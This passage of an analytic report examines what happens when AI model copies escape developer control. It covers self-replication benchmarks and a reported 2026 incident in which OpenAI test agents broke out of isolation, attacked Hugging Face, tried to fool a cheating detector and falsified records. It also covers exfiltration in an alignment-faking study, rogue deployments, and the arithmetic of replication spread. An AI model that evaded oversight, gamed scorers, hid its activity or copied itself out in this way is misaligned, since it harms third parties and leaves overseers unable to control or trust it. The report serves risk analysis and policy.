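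The group can download a harness for free and use the copy to improve it. The Mendel Gödel Machine's search took 40 hours on eight H100s, which would cost roughly $800 to $1,300 at the same rates. If the group wants a better coding agent, it can use public benchmarks as the acceptance test, but for most other purposes it would have to write its own test.

Training a successor from scratch is much harder. A large training run takes about 10²⁶ operations, and an H100 can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ per second, so the time needed is

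10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × number of chips) seconds

This comes to about 500 years with 16 chips, 290 days with 10,000 and 29 days with 100,000.

| What the holder needs | Small group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to run and fine-tune the copy | Can rent them | Probably has them |
| A harness | Free to download | Free to download |
| An acceptance test | Public benchmarks, mostly for coding | Can pay experts to build new ones |
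| Data to train a successor | Hard to collect and clean | Can collect it, given time |
| Chips to train a successor | Out of reach | The main limit, if others restrict sales |
| Skilled people | Scarce | Has them, but they may lack the developer's unpublished methods |

A small group can therefore keep improving the harness and fine-tuning the model, but it is stuck with that generation of model. A state with its own AI companies can go further. In both cases, the copy can do some of the skilled work itself.

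### Why the off switch does not reach the copy

A stolen or leaked copy, like a licensed copy or open weights, never has to contact the developer's computers, so the developer can't update it, monitor it or shut it down. A developer could ship its model with software that requires permission before each use, but anyone who has the unencrypted weights can run them with different software.

The developer could also demand that the holder delete the copy. The holder can show an inspector a wiped disk, but can't prove that no other disk holds a copy. Even a developer searching its own computers can miss one. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI shut down a family of internal research models. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff had reported all work with these models stopped and the weights locked down by 23 July, but on 29 July OpenAI found another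 saved version from the same family and shut it down too. An inspector dealing with an unwilling holder would have much less access than OpenAI had.

### Tests of self-replication

The holder of a copy could also be the AI system itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the weights, the harness and the software needed to run them.

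In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 20 kinds of task, such as obtaining computing power, copying out weights and keeping a copy running. On 15 of the 20, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous threshold, since a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would meet it. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute scored each task separately, so the results do not measure how often a model could complete the whole sequence.

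In a 2026 test, Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research instructed an agent to break into a machine they had prepared, copy a model and harness to it, and start the copy. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused.

| Model | Runs | Broke in | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
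| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The Claude models could already break into these machines in 2025. Their later improvement was in installing a large model and getting it working. They copied Qwen's weights because a hosted model has no access to its own weights. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single instruction and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

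Copies multiply only if each one produces more than one working copy, on average, before somebody stops it. If a copy tries *n* machines and succeeds on a fraction *p* of them, the condition is

*n* × *p* > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, trying four machines would be enough. The larger Qwen model succeeded only 6% of the time on the third machine in a chain, and at that rate a copy would have to try 17 machines. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take about ten days to notice an intruder, according to a figure Air and colleagues cite.

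The main obstacle is probably finding enough suitable machines, since each needs powerful chips, an internet connection and a weakness that the agent can exploit. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could find such machines for itself. Their instructions named the machines, which had each been prepared with one easy weakness and no further defences.

These tests measure ability, and there is less evidence that models would replicate without being told to. As of December 2025, the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. In an earlier experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then chose to copy out what the test presented as its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

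### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but some got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

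Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

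The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer detected cheating, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to evade, so the attack did not improve their scores.

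Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the main attack. It had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and on 27 June its on-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test could continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents.

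The damage could have spread to many other users, since developers around the world download models from Hugging Face. The news site The Record reported that Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models, datasets or software supply chain. One agent proposed a change to the company's private code, but it was never merged. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

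### Whether a model has copied itself out

Nobody has publicly reported a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control, in this incident or any other. In the Palisade experiments, the models that copied themselves had been told to, and anyone could already download their weights.

That does not prove it has never happened. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how far the security breach went. The forum post *But have the weights left the server* argued that after every escape, a developer should have to show that no copy got out. Some commenters thought an escape of the weights was unlikely in OpenAI's case, because AI companies normally keep the weights on different computers from those where agents run commands. An agent can therefore break out of its test environment without getting any closer to the weights. This is a good reason to doubt that the weights left, but the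 request for evidence is still reasonable, because OpenAI took days to notice the agents, and on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of its internal research clusters.

One commenter noted that an agent might not need to take its weights. With a copy of its harness and a stolen password, it could keep running on the developer's servers without anyone knowing. METR calls this a rogue deployment and studied the risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment.

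A developer that finds a rogue deployment can stop it, because the weights are still on the developer's own machines. It also has to remove whatever the agents left behind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, on 19 July, a different OpenAI model found key material from the earlier agents' activity and used it to create a new administrator login. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. In Palisade's tests, the fastest copies took about that long to make.

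### Showing where a copy came from

If a suspicious model appears on the market, its original developer may want to prove where it came from. One method is a fingerprint, a secret prompt that the developer has trained the model to answer in an unusual way. If an unrelated model had a one in a thousand chance of giving the right reply to each prompt, its chance of getting three separate prompts right would be about one in a billion. Jiashu Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 that such fingerprints could survive later fine-tuning. A fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, and it works because, like other backdoors, it is hard to find without knowing the secret prompt.

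A watermark marks the text a model writes. In a 2023 method by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a program uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary before each token, for example into two random halves, and nudges the model towards one half. In a text of *T* tokens, ordinary writing would take about *T*/2 from the favoured halves. If the text has *g* of them, the evidence for a watermark is

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

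With 130 favoured tokens out of 200, *z* is 4.2, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

The program that chooses the tokens adds the watermark, so a thief who runs the weights with other software can leave it out. The watermark is more useful against distillation. Tom Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, which they could detect even when only 5% of the training text carried it.

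Both kinds of evidence require access to the suspect model or its answers, which a group using its copy in private will not give. They also establish only where the copy came from. The older Mistral model that leaked in 2024 carried a watermark, according to the company's chief executive, but this did not help recover the copies people had already downloaded.

### Chips, hosts and the police

Restricting chip sales does little to stop a copy from running, since a small model needs only one chip. It can delay a successor, which needs thousands, but smuggling weakens the effect. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By the earlier formula, 140,000 chips working together could do 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks,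 though smuggled chips go to many different buyers.

In January 2025 the US government also issued a rule requiring a licence to send certain model weights abroad, but it withdrew the rule that May. Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* quotes the government's warning that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". A licence rule lets prosecutors bring another charge, but it is unlikely to stop a thief from sending the weights abroad.

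Cloud companies have more direct power, because they can switch off the machines a copy runs on, but they first have to notice the copy. The larger Qwen model is a file of about 119 gigabytes, and moving a file that size and then keeping the chips busy looks like ordinary AI work. Checking customers' identities would make it harder for a rogue agent to rent machines, since passing such checks was one of the tasks that models struggled with in RepliBench. But in the July incident, the agents used four accounts belonging to other people, who may have passed every check.

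Sites that host models can remove a copy when its owner complains, but with the same limits as GitHub's removal of Claude Code. On one such site, Hugging Face, the security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. If a stolen model turned up under a new name, a site would have to pick it out from thousands of modified models that people can legally share.

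Police can arrest a thief and seize computers, but often long after the theft. A jury convicted Linwei Ding nearly three years after he finished copying Google's files. Police have occasionally deleted harmful software remotely. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,200 American computers with court approval. The FBI could do this because PlugX received commands from a control server and had a built-in command to delete itself. A model that copied itself might have neither a control server nor a delete command. There would also be no thief to arrest, and the owner of each machine might be a victim who did not know the copy was there.

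### What the law requires after a loss

A developer that loses control of a model may have to report it under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, or New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
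|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
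| EU code of practice | Among other incidents, serious security breaches, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | The AI Office | 5 days for such a breach |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 does not require a developer to report the theft of its model weights on that ground alone until somebody is hurt. This seems a serious gap, because a warning is most useful before the thief has done any harm. The EU code covers thefts that have injured nobody. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, so the theft of an unreleased model may fall outside the Act.

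The Hugging Face incident shows that the Californian definition can be hard to apply. Nobody was injured, so the main question is whether the models deceived their developer. SB 53 covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not people, so lawyers could dispute whether this counts as deceiving the developer.

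SB 53's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't notice a theft. OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it, faster than any of these deadlines require, but that discovery came nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers.

Reporting a copy that runs elsewhere can help other people limit the damage, though it does not bring the copy back. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. Replacing a stolen password makes the old one useless, but training a new model after the weights are stolen does not stop the stolen model from working.
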